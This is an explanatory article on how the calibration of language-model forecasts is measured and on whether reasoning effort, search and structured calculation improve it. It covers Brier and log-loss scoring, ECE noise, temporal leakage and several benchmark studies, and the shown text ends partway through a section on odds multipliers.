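# Whether reasoning, review, retrieval and averaging improve the calibration of language model forecasts

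## How the calibration of a forecast is measured

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that a central bank cuts interest rates by June. A single forecast is hard to prove wrong, because events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, but many forecasts can be checked together. A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes justify, while an underconfident one stays too close to 50%, which is also called hedging.

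Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce such forecasts on elections, wars, prices and sport. A model can answer at once with only a number, which is called a direct forecast. It can also deliberate first, by writing out its reasoning (a chain of thought), revising a draft, reading news articles or making several forecasts to be averaged. People hope that deliberation will make forecasts more accurate and their stated probabilities more trustworthy. These are separate improvements, but the most common scores combine them, so testing whether deliberation helps calibration requires careful measurement.

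### Questions, outcomes and the reliability diagram

Forecasting research uses questions with fixed wording, a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example, dated 12 December 2023, about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. The question resolved on 14 March 2024, when the answer was settled as "yes". Many questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on events, or from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus. Others come from templates applied to public data. For instance, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated test of forecasting systems, includes a question about whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

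Once enough questions have resolved, a researcher can sort the forecasts into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plot a reliability diagram, with the average forecast in each bin on the horizontal axis and the share of those events that happened on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. If they are overconfident, the line is too flat. For example, events given 90% might happen 75% of the time, and events given 10% might happen 25% of the time. If they are underconfident, the line is too steep. A line that lies below the diagonal everywhere shows a general bias towards "yes", with probabilities that are too high throughout the range.

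Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With nₖ of the N forecasts in bin k:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × | average forecast in bin k − share of events in bin k that happened |

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 means that the stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by ten percentage points on average. Overconfidence and underconfidence can produce the same ECE, so readers also need a reliability diagram to see the direction of the error when ECE changes.

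### The Brier score and log loss

Most forecasting studies lead with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. A 90% forecast costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Log loss uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened:

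Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [ oᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Always answering 50% gives a log loss of 0.69. Log loss and the Brier score differ on confident errors. A 99% forecast of an event that fails to happen scores 0.98 on the Brier score, close to its maximum of 1, but 4.6 in log loss, and a 100% forecast that fails has infinite log loss. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, defends this severity with the example of a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. MacKay also shows that the Brier score is equally sensitive to a small error in the probability everywhere on the scale, while the sensitivity of log loss is proportional to 1/(p(1−p)) for an event of probability p. Log loss therefore penalizes a one-point error about a 1% event about 25 times as heavily as a one-point error about a 50% event.

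Both scores are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove this for the Brier score in *Foresight Arena*, a design for a forecasting benchmark. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, is not proper because it counts forecasts of 51% and 99% the same. For that reason, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

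### Splitting the Brier score

The same algebra shows what a Brier score contains. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability pₖ into one group. Let wₖ be the group's share of the questions, qₖ the frequency with which its events happened, and ȳ the frequency over all questions. The average score inside the group is (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ): a squared calibration gap, plus the scatter that remains because some events in the group happened and others did not. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the remaining step. Averaged over the groups, that scatter equals the scatter of the whole question set minus the spread between the groups, which gives

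Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

or, in words,

Brier = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973. Papers usually follow him in calling the calibration error "reliability" and discrimination "resolution", so a higher reliability figure means worse calibration. The decomposition is exact when all forecasts in a group are equal and approximate when a group spans a range.

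Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.0475 when one in twenty does, so Brier scores from different question sets cannot be compared. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separated events that happened from events that did not. A forecaster who answers every question with the overall base rate has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

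Suppose forecaster A answers 100 questions directly, deliberates, and returns as forecaster B with new answers to the same 100 questions.

| | Forecaster A (before) | Forecaster B (after) |
|---|---|---|
| Low forecasts | 40% on 50 questions; 20 happen | 10% on 50 questions; 10 happen |
| High forecasts | 60% on 50 questions; 30 happen | 90% on 50 questions; 40 happen |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.17 |
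| Calibration error (squared) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Discrimination | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Log loss | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the events it forecast at 40% happened, and 60% of those it forecast at 60%. Forecaster B is overconfident, because 20% of the events it forecast at 10% happened, and only 80% of those it forecast at 90%. B still has a much better Brier score. Deliberation improved the score by 0.08 through better discrimination and worsened it by only 0.01 through miscalibration, since the score squares the ten-point gap between forecast and frequency. A study that reported only the Brier score would show a clear improvement, even though the stated probabilities had become less trustworthy. A better Brier score is therefore not enough to show that deliberation improves calibration.

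If B had said 20% and 80% for the same groups, its Brier score would have been 0.16, with no calibration error. If B had instead said 1% and 99%, its Brier score would have been 0.196, still better than A's. But its log loss would have risen to 0.93, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The choice of score can therefore determine whether an overconfident forecaster looks better or worse than a cautious one.

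Measuring calibration without discrimination can also make the better forecaster look worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One in five of the 10% forecasts comes true and none of the 0.5% forecasts does, so the ECE is about 0.01. These forecasts are more useful despite the higher ECE, and their Brier score is lower (0.0085 against 0.0099).

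Two further measures appear often. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counted as half. Forecaster A scores 0.60 and forecaster B 0.80, while random guessing would score 0.50. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it doesn't change when one formula stretches or shrinks them all. A statistical correction of this kind can therefore improve calibration afterwards but not discrimination. The Brier skill score, 1 − (Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score), compares a forecaster with a simple baseline, usually the base rate. It is 0.04 for A and 0.32 for B, and negative for anyone who does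 worse than the baseline.

### Ranges for numerical questions

Some questions ask how much instead of whether, and a forecaster can answer with a range: 90% sure that the figure will fall between 100 and 200. Calibration then becomes coverage, the share of true values that land inside the stated ranges. For lower bounds lᵢ, upper bounds uᵢ and true values yᵢ:

Coverage = (1/N) × number of questions with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ

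A forecaster's 90% ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time. If they contain it less often, they are too narrow, which is another form of overconfidence. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models a news archive to search and asked them for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the true value 79.1% of the time, and the weakest model's ranges did so 61.5% of the time.

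A forecaster could achieve 90% coverage regardless of skill by giving an infinitely wide range on nine questions out of ten and a very narrow one on the tenth. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore add an interval score, which penalizes both width and misses. For a 90% range, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value fell outside. If the true value is 210, a range of 100 to 200 has a penalty of 100 + 200 = 300, while a range of 90 to 220 has a penalty of 130. They compute the score on logarithms so that a question about populations does not outweigh one about percentages. The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-5.1's ranges contained slightly fewer true values than GPT-5.4's (74.6% against 75.3%) but had a clearly better interval score because they were better placed for their width.

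### One number, two readings

Suppose a model is asked whether a central bank will cut rates by June and replies "no, 80". The 80 could be the probability of a cut, though then the "no" makes little sense, or it could be the model's confidence in its own answer, which would put the probability of a cut at 20%. If the bank doesn't cut rates by June, the Brier score is 0.64 under the first reading and 0.04 under the second.

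A model's stated confidence can mean the probability that the answer is "yes" or the probability that the model's own answer is correct. In the prompt for KalshiBench, the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asks for the model's confidence that the answer is "yes" but also tells it that at 70% confidence it should be correct about 70% of the time. For open questions, such as who will win a prize, confidence can only mean the probability that the model's answer is correct. Sarfati and colleagues therefore treat a prediction as an answer, a confidence, and a record of whether the answer was correct. Under this definition, 5% confidence in a named winner means the model doubts its answer, whereas a 5% probability that an event happens is a confident forecast that it won't.

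Even when the prompt is clear, measured calibration can depend on whether a forecast is read as the probability of an event or as confidence in a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on 50 questions, of which 30 happen, and 30% on another 50, of which 10 happen. Read as event probabilities, the forecasts in both groups are ten points too high, and the ECE is 0.10. Read as confidence in an answer, they become "yes" with 70% confidence on the first 50 and "no" with 70% confidence on the rest. The forecaster is right 30 times in the first group and 40 times in the second, or 70 times out of 100, so the ECE is 0. Overconfidence in the "yes" answers cancels underconfidence in the "no" answers. Figures computed under one reading should therefore not be compared with figures computed under the other.

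### Why ECE is noisy

In small samples, much of the ECE is due to chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 100 questions spread evenly over ten bins has an expected ECE of about 0.10, the same as the overconfident forecaster B. Each bin holds only ten events, so a bin with a 65% forecast cannot match it exactly, because that would require 6.5 events to happen. Chance pushes the observed frequency up in some bins and down in others, and these deviations do not cancel because ECE counts every gap as positive. The expected ECE is still about 0.06 with 300 questions and about 0.03 with 1,000.

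The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all of forecaster B's answers go into a single bin, the average forecast is 50% and half the events happened, so the ECE falls from 0.10 to 0. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports this kind of underestimate in practice, with image classifiers whose confidence values nearly all fell into one or two of the customary 15 bins. Using too many bins leaves too few cases in each. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that with finite samples binned ECE can be above or below the true error, and that adding bins does not reliably help. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) notes that bins of equal width can be almost empty, and that giving each bin the same number of forecasts avoids this.

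*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper bound on the bias of binned ECE that shrinks slowly as the number of questions grows. The number of bins that minimises the bound is proportional to the cube root of the number of questions. With that many bins, the bound is inversely proportional to the same cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many questions.

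A before-and-after comparison should at least use the same bins on both sides and attach an interval to the difference. The interval usually comes from the bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, recomputes the measure and repeats this thousands of times. When a model has answered each question several times, the bootstrap has to draw questions rather than individual answers, as Sarfati and colleagues do, because ten runs on one election share one outcome. Even then, deliberation moves forecasts into different bins, which changes the amount of ECE due to chance, because outcomes vary less near 0% and 100% than near 50%. A small change in ECE on a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence that calibration has changed.

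### What a fair test needs

To measure the effect of deliberation, a researcher should keep the model, the questions and the available information the same, change a single step, and use enough questions to detect a difference. Comparing two different models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they also differ in training data, size and many other ways. If the deliberating version also reads the news, the researcher can't tell whether the reasoning or the news caused the difference.

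A model's Brier score depends on the topics of the questions it is given. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models, without search, on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved in mid-2025 or later, the Brier score of Claude Opus 4.1 ranged from 0.102 on geopolitics to 0.205 on sport. The largest difference between any two Claude models on matched questions was 0.009, so a small change in the mix of topics could hide an effect of that size.

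Their split of Claude Opus's scores by date is a real case similar to the 100-question example. The Brier score improved from 0.207 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.193 on those from mid-2025 on. Calibration error fell from 0.023 to 0.012, but discrimination also fell, from 0.048 to 0.034, so the model was worse at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. The later questions were also easier, with base-rate uncertainty lower by 0.018, more than the whole improvement in the Brier score.

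The remedy is to take the difference question by question:

Δ = (1/n) Σ [ (pᵢ after − oᵢ)² − (pᵢ before − oᵢ)² ]

Subtracting one version's score from the other's on the same questions removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. It also makes the Brier split easier to interpret. Base-rate uncertainty is the same for both versions, so any difference in score must come from calibration or discrimination. The comparison must include only questions that both versions answered. One Claude model returned a usable probability on only 1,152 of 1,502 later questions. Because such failures are not random, Li and colleagues compared it with other models on those 1,152 alone.

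Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many questions are needed to detect a difference between a forecaster and a market price. Their algebra applies to any two forecasts of the same event. If the forecasts differ by d and the event has probability q, the variance of the difference in Brier score is 4q(1 − q)d². With forecasts 15 percentage points apart, events near 50%, a one-sided 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the required number of questions is about 0.139/Δ², where Δ is the difference in Brier score to be detected. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 56 questions, 0.02 takes about 350, and 0.01 takes about 1,400. These figures assume that outcomes are independent. Twenty questions that all depend on one election provide far less information than twenty unrelated ones, so the true requirement is usually higher. Forecaster B's overconfidence changed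 the Brier score by only 0.01, so a test just large enough to show that deliberation improves the score may be far too small to show its effect on calibration.

### Leakage

Waiting for events to resolve takes months, so many researchers ask models to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. This risks leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model through its training or its search results. For example, if a model was trained on text up to the end of 2025, its training data may include the result of an election held that summer, in which case its forecast would be partly recall. A valid question therefore has to resolve after the model's training data ends.

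Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to tell users the date after which a model becomes unreliable, and Paleka and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information on any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When a prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date and place of their November summit. The answer could have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed the plan in October. The model's release date is a safer limit. ForecastBench is stricter still and uses only questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

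The selection of questions can leak an answer even to a model with no memory of the event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who is tested in 2025 and knows that the question has already been settled can deduce "no", because "yes" could not have been settled before 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier data set had resolved early in this way.

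Search is a larger source of leaked answers. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran searches for about 390 resolved questions with the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo set to each question's opening day. At least one page revealed the answer on 41% of questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo. Some pages had been updated but kept an old date, some had sidebars with current headlines, and some had wrong timestamps. On 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer, the model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong hints or the answer itself. Its score with no pages was 0.244, so the clean pages made almost no difference. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a more careful setup, with date-limited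 search, a second model that screens results for leaks, date limits on every data tool and a block on the sites that announce the answers.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned later only partly prevents later facts from influencing its forecasts. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, gave three models this instruction and measured how much of the reasoning behind each forecast relied on later facts. The share was 1.0% to 5.2% on questions whose answers the models could have memorised, and 0.2% to 0.6% on questions that resolved after their training. When the models used date-filtered search, the share rose to between 17% and 19% even on the second set, whose answers they could not have memorised.

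Even a small leak of the outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)², so a leak with w = 0.5 yields 75% of the Brier score improvement that a full leak would. They tested this by training two copies of one model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The usual check for leaks, comparing scores before and after the training cutoff, cannot establish that a test is free of them. Four of five leading models did significantly better on the older half of a question set, even though every question had resolved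 after their training ended, because their knowledge was fresher near the cutoff.

The same pull can make an overconfident forecaster look underconfident. With w = 0.5, forecaster B's 10% forecasts rise to 55% for the ten events that happened and fall to 5% for the forty that did not. B's 90% forecasts rise to 95% for the forty events that happened and fall to 45% for the ten that did not. Every event with a forecast above 50% now happened and every event with a forecast below 50% did not, so the forecasts look underconfident. A leaky search tool could therefore appear to cure overconfidence without improving the forecaster's judgement. Testing the same model on the same questions with and without search doesn't prevent this, because only the version that searches receives the leak.

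## The same model with reasoning off, on and turned up

A reasoning model writes working text before it answers, and researchers can change how much it writes without changing the model. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as "none", "low" and "high". If the model's weights are public, researchers can also supply an empty reasoning block and make the model answer from there. Either way, the model and the questions stay the same, so the comparison is close to a fair test of reasoning. It is less fair when the model can search for news, because the model often searches more when it reasons more.

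Experiments comparing the same model with and without reasoning have produced very different results. Sarfati and colleagues found that removing the reasoning hardly changed a forecasting model's stated confidence. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) found that GPT 5.5's probabilities were far worse with reasoning off than on.

### Answering with an empty reasoning block

Sarfati and colleagues tested Eternis-Forecaster 32B, one of the models that the company Eternis trained for forecasting. The questions were open-ended, such as where the first court hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence would be held. The model had to give a short answer and its confidence that the answer was correct. Most prompts on the main test included five news articles, and the instructions explained that the stated confidence would be scored with a Brier rule.

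For the forced answers, the researchers ended the prompt with an empty reasoning block and then the marker that opens the answer, so the model had to answer immediately. For the free answers, it reasoned as usual. It answered each question ten times in each way, on three sets of questions.

| Question set | Questions | News articles in the prompt | Rank correlation of stated confidence, forced and free | Forced answer matches the most common free answer |
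|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (OpenForesight) | 302 | Yes | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 491 | Yes | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, first quarter of 2026 | 330 | No | 0.78 | 56% |

A rank correlation of 0.90 means that the model ranked the questions from least to most certain in nearly the same order with and without reasoning. The researchers also found no systematic rise or fall in confidence, which a rank correlation does not measure. Reasoning made the most difference on the set without news articles, although those questions also differ from the others in date and topic.

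Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 percentage points, and by less on the other two sets. If average confidence stayed the same, average overconfidence would fall by 1.9 points. The smaller 8B model in the same family stated about 50% confidence on average and was right about 37% of the time, and 1.9 points is about a seventh of that 13-point gap. This calculation covers only averages. The researchers did not report the ECE of the forced answers, which could have changed in either direction because many individual forecasts can move even with a correlation of 0.90.

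Reasoning changed the probabilities of the model's answers, though its stated confidence did not show this. Before a language model writes an answer, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the text, so researchers can measure how likely it is to write each candidate answer. Sarfati and colleagues measured these probabilities first with an empty reasoning block and then with the model's own reasoning in place. On 67% of the questions, reasoning made the leading answer more likely. When the answer without reasoning was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4% of cases and kept it in 72%. In the remaining 24% or so, it presumably switched to another wrong answer.

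With reasoning, the model repeated its answers more consistently on most questions without becoming much more accurate. Its confidence therefore rose when measured by that consistency, but the confidence it stated at the end did not change. Whether reasoning appears to cause overconfidence can thus depend on which kind of confidence a study measures.

When the forced answer was wrong, the correct answer was usually not among the candidates, which explains why reasoning corrected so few errors. To see where reasoning could help, the researchers split the main test into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over different answers before reasoning. Accuracy rose from 54% to 56% in the most concentrated third, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the most scattered third. They conclude that reasoning helps mainly in the middle third, but the gain was just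 as large in the most scattered third, and a hundred questions per group are too few to distinguish a two-point gain from a four-point one. The three gains also average more than the 1.9 points reported for the whole test, so they are rough.

Sarfati and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide from the forced answer whether the model should reason. This cut the generated text by 30% to 47% and kept accuracy within about one point of full reasoning. A version that relied on stated confidence worked less well. Stated confidence reflected how hard a question was rather than whether reasoning would change the answer.

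### What the model's internal activity reveals

If reasoning does not determine the model's stated confidence, the information behind that confidence must already be present when the model finishes reading the question. Sarfati and colleagues looked for this information with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They trained each probe on the 8B model's forecasts, labelled by whether the answer proved correct, and left the model unchanged. They tried all 36 layers and several points from the beginning of the reasoning to the end.

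Probes applied to the prompt alone, before any reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76, and the model's stated confidence after full reasoning scored 0.758. Most of the model's information about which answers would be right was therefore available before it generated any text, which agrees with the forced-answer result for the larger model.

The probe that the researchers chose reads the activations late in the reasoning. On 3,020 answers to the 302 test questions, it had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence. The two measures separated right from wrong answers almost equally well (the probe's AUROC was 0.756), so the probe's advantage was in calibration. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% but much too high above it. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time.

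The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one Sarfati and colleagues draw, which is that this overconfidence comes more from how the model reports its confidence than from what it knows about its own accuracy. The probe learned from thousands of resolved questions how often answers like these turn out to be correct, while the stated confidence had no such correction. A simple formula fitted to the stated numbers on the same questions might have removed much of the error. When the researchers tested a correction of that kind on mathematics problems, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), though the probe was still better at separating right from wrong answers.

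The gap between stated confidence and a probe was larger in two general-purpose models without the Eternis training. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE was 0.287 for stated confidence and 0.054 for the probe. For GLM-4.5-Air, it was 0.255 and 0.102. The 8B model's probe was much less well calibrated on new kinds of questions, though still better than stated confidence. On Al Jazeera questions, the probe's ECE was 0.140, against 0.178 for stated confidence.

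The 8B model's stated confidence also doesn't reflect how much its answers vary between runs, which is an easily observed sign of doubt. The researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random. The share of runs that agreed on the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but the average stated confidence stayed near 50% when it should have fallen too.

### GPT 5.5 at five levels of effort

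Goel and colleagues tested agents, language models that can use tools and take many steps without supervision. The test environment, FutureSim, replays the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. On each simulated day, the agent can search an archive of news published up to that date, submit or revise forecasts, and move on to the next day. The archive holds 7.36 million articles, and the agent cannot reach the live web. When a question resolves, the agent receives the answer and its score.

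The 330 questions come from Al Jazeera articles, and probably overlap heavily with the 330 in the last row of the table above, which have the same source and period. One asks who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The agent has to think of the possible answers itself and can spread its probability over as many as five. The score for each question is

Score = 1 − Σ (pₒ − yₒ)²

where pₒ is the probability given to outcome o, and yₒ is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for the others. The sum covers every outcome the agent named, plus the true one if the agent missed it. Goel and colleagues call this a Brier skill score, although it differs from the measure of that name defined earlier. A certain and correct forecast scores 1, declining to forecast scores 0, and a certain but wrong forecast scores −1.

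They illustrate it with the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won. A forecast of 55% for the Seahawks, 25% for the Chiefs and 10% for the 49ers scores 0.725. A forecast of 55% for the Chiefs, 20% for the Bills, 15% for the Seahawks and 10% for the 49ers scores −0.075, even though it includes the winner.

Unlike an ordinary Brier score, this one gives some information about calibration through its sign. If an agent's probabilities match the true chances, its expected score is the sum of their squares, which cannot be negative. A clearly negative average over many questions therefore means that the agent put too much probability on wrong answers. In the simplest case, an agent names one answer per question with confidence p and is right a share a of the time. Its average score is

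2ap − p² = p(2a − p)

which is negative whenever confidence is more than twice the accuracy. An agent that is right 25% of the time scores 0.06 if it always says 25%, exactly 0 if it says 50%, and −0.5 if it says 100%.

Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 at all five of its effort levels. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the agent's most probable answer was right, rose with effort up to "high" and then levelled off. The skill score followed the same pattern, but setting reasoning to "none" hurt it much more than accuracy and made it extremely negative. They plot these results but don't give the values. Without reasoning, GPT 5.5 still found a fair share of the right answers but assigned far too much probability to the wrong ones. The researchers conclude that reasoning is important for calibration, and observed that models spend a good deal of their reasoning text deciding which probability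 to submit.

More reasoning did not make GPT 5.5 well calibrated. At the highest effort, its accuracy was about 25%. It gave 27.4% of its wrong final answers a probability of at least 50%, and 9.1% a probability of at least 75%. Even a calibrated forecaster makes some confident errors, so these percentages alone don't show overconfidence. But the 9.1% amounts to about 23 wrong answers on the 330 questions. If GPT 5.5 were calibrated at 75% and above, it would also have had at least 68 right answers in that range. It had only about 82 right answers in total, so overconfidence is the more likely explanation.

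Part of that overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They removed those that models could already answer confidently from news up to June 2025. Removing questions on which a model is confident and right makes it look more overconfident on the rest. This affects the absolute scores, but all effort levels were compared on the same questions.

### Why the two experiments disagree

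GPT 5.5 made many more tool calls in FutureSim at high effort than at lower levels, so higher effort probably meant reading more news as well as more reasoning. Goel and colleagues ran two further tests at the highest effort. In the first, they stopped adding new articles after the first simulated day. Accuracy on the last day was 17.9% instead of 24.8%, and the skill score eventually became negative because the agent kept revising its forecasts and grew more confident without new evidence. In the second, the model received only the results of a single search for each question, and its score was highly negative. A shortage of evidence can therefore produce a very bad score even when the model reasons as much as it can. The effort comparison does not separate the effect of missing reasoning at "none" from the effect of less searching.

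The answer format is a second difference. Eternis-Forecaster had to give one answer and a probability for it. GPT 5.5 had to think of several outcomes and divide its probability among them, which leaves more to reason about. A separate FutureSim test suggests that dividing probability well is a different skill from picking the right answer. When GPT 5.5 forecast each question on its own, one day before the answer came out, its accuracy was 31.2% instead of 24.8%, but its skill score did not improve. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the model distributing probability poorly over the possible outcomes.

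The effect of reasoning may also depend on how a model was trained. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3 that judge scientific evidence with and without reasoning. The reasoning version did better at first, but the difference disappeared after the researchers trained the models on proper scores. Eternis-Forecaster had also been trained to forecast before the forced-answer test, so it may have learned to state a suitable confidence without writing out its reasoning.

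Giving GPT 5.5 the same articles at every effort level and asking for a single answer would separate the effect of reasoning from the first two explanations, but FutureSim does not include that experiment. For now, the forced-answer experiment is the cleaner test of reasoning alone, because FutureSim tests reasoning and searching together. However, the forced-answer experiment covers only one specialised model, and FutureSim is closer to how people use forecasting agents.

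### Reasoning effort and the width of ranges

In one part of QuantSightBench, Qin and Andriushchenko gave four models numerical questions with a short background text and no search tool. They asked for 90% ranges at different levels of reasoning effort. One question asked for the size of the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025. The table gives the coverage of the ranges, with the interval score (lower is better) in brackets.

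| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65.4% (7.45) | 69.9% (8.35) | 77.1% (7.43) | 63.1% (8.62) |
| Medium | 69.7% (7.05) | 71.4% (8.12) | 78.4% (6.97) | not available |
| High | 72.6% (6.74) | 72.7% (7.80) | 76.0% (7.42) | 65.0% (8.29) |

Opus 4.5 gained the most. Its coverage rose by seven points from low to high effort, which closed a little less than a third of the gap to 90%. With about 1,000 questions, the difference between two coverage figures has a standard error of about two points if the two sets of errors are independent. The change for Opus is well beyond that, but the changes for Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 are not. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this, because the models answered the same questions at each level. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort on both measures, but its lower coverage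 at high effort could easily be due to chance.

Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that more reasoning generally makes the ranges both better calibrated and sharper, meaning narrower for the same reliability. The interval scores do not fully establish that the ranges are sharper, because widening ranges that are too narrow also improves the score by avoiding the heavy penalty for misses. Opus may have placed its ranges better after more reasoning, or it may only have widened them. The average width at each effort level would help settle this, but the results table does not include it.

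The small gains in this test do not extend to every model or task. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which models estimated quantities and gave 95% ranges. For the reasoning models as a group, effort did not significantly change the size of the errors or the score for the stated uncertainty. Four of nine models did show significant effects, but in different directions. The ranges contained the true value at most 44% of the time for any combination of model and effort level, and models without reasoning were about as overconfident. The ranges would typically have had to be two to five times as wide to contain the true value 95% of the time. Larger models did better, so the choice of model mattered more in this experiment than reasoning effort.

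A more recent benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), uses simulated worlds so that a forecast can be compared with an event's probability instead of a single yes-or-no outcome. The researchers paused computer simulations, including a city-building game and a strategy game, and described their state to 24 models. They then restarted each simulation 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers. If an event happened in 300 of the restarts, its true probability was close to 30%. The researchers measured excess loss, which is how much worse a forecast scores than the true probability would.

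In both the strategy game and the city game, every model ran at its lowest available reasoning level where that could be controlled, so the results cannot show what more reasoning would change. In the strategy game, ranges that should have contained 90% of the outcomes contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. In the city game, the same models gave average forecasts of 5% to 30% for events whose true probability averaged 1.5%. The models were thus overconfident in their ranges but not confident enough that rare events wouldn't happen. Neither result measures calibration alone. Ranges can miss because they are in the wrong place as well as because they are too narrow, and the models saw only a written summary of each world, so even a good forecaster could not have identified every rare event as rare.

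### Replacing free reasoning with a calculation

More reasoning might help less than a better procedure. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* that forecasting agents usually collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then attach a probability without showing a calculation that connects it to the evidence. Their system, AuditForecast, makes the agent calculate the forecast in steps.

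The agent first looks for a statistical model that suits the question. For a question about whether a share price will end the week above a certain level, it might assume that price changes follow a standard bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. It then searches for the numbers this model needs, such as how much the price usually varies, and computes a base probability. Next it lists relevant facts that the model leaves out and gives each one a multiplier, which it applies to the odds, p/(1 − p):

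final odds = base odds × multiplier₁ × multiplier₂ × …

Suppose the base probability is 30%, or odds of 0.43. If one piece of news favours the event and multiplies the odds by 1.5, and another counts against it and multiplies them by 0.8, the odds become 0.51 and the forecast rises to 34%.

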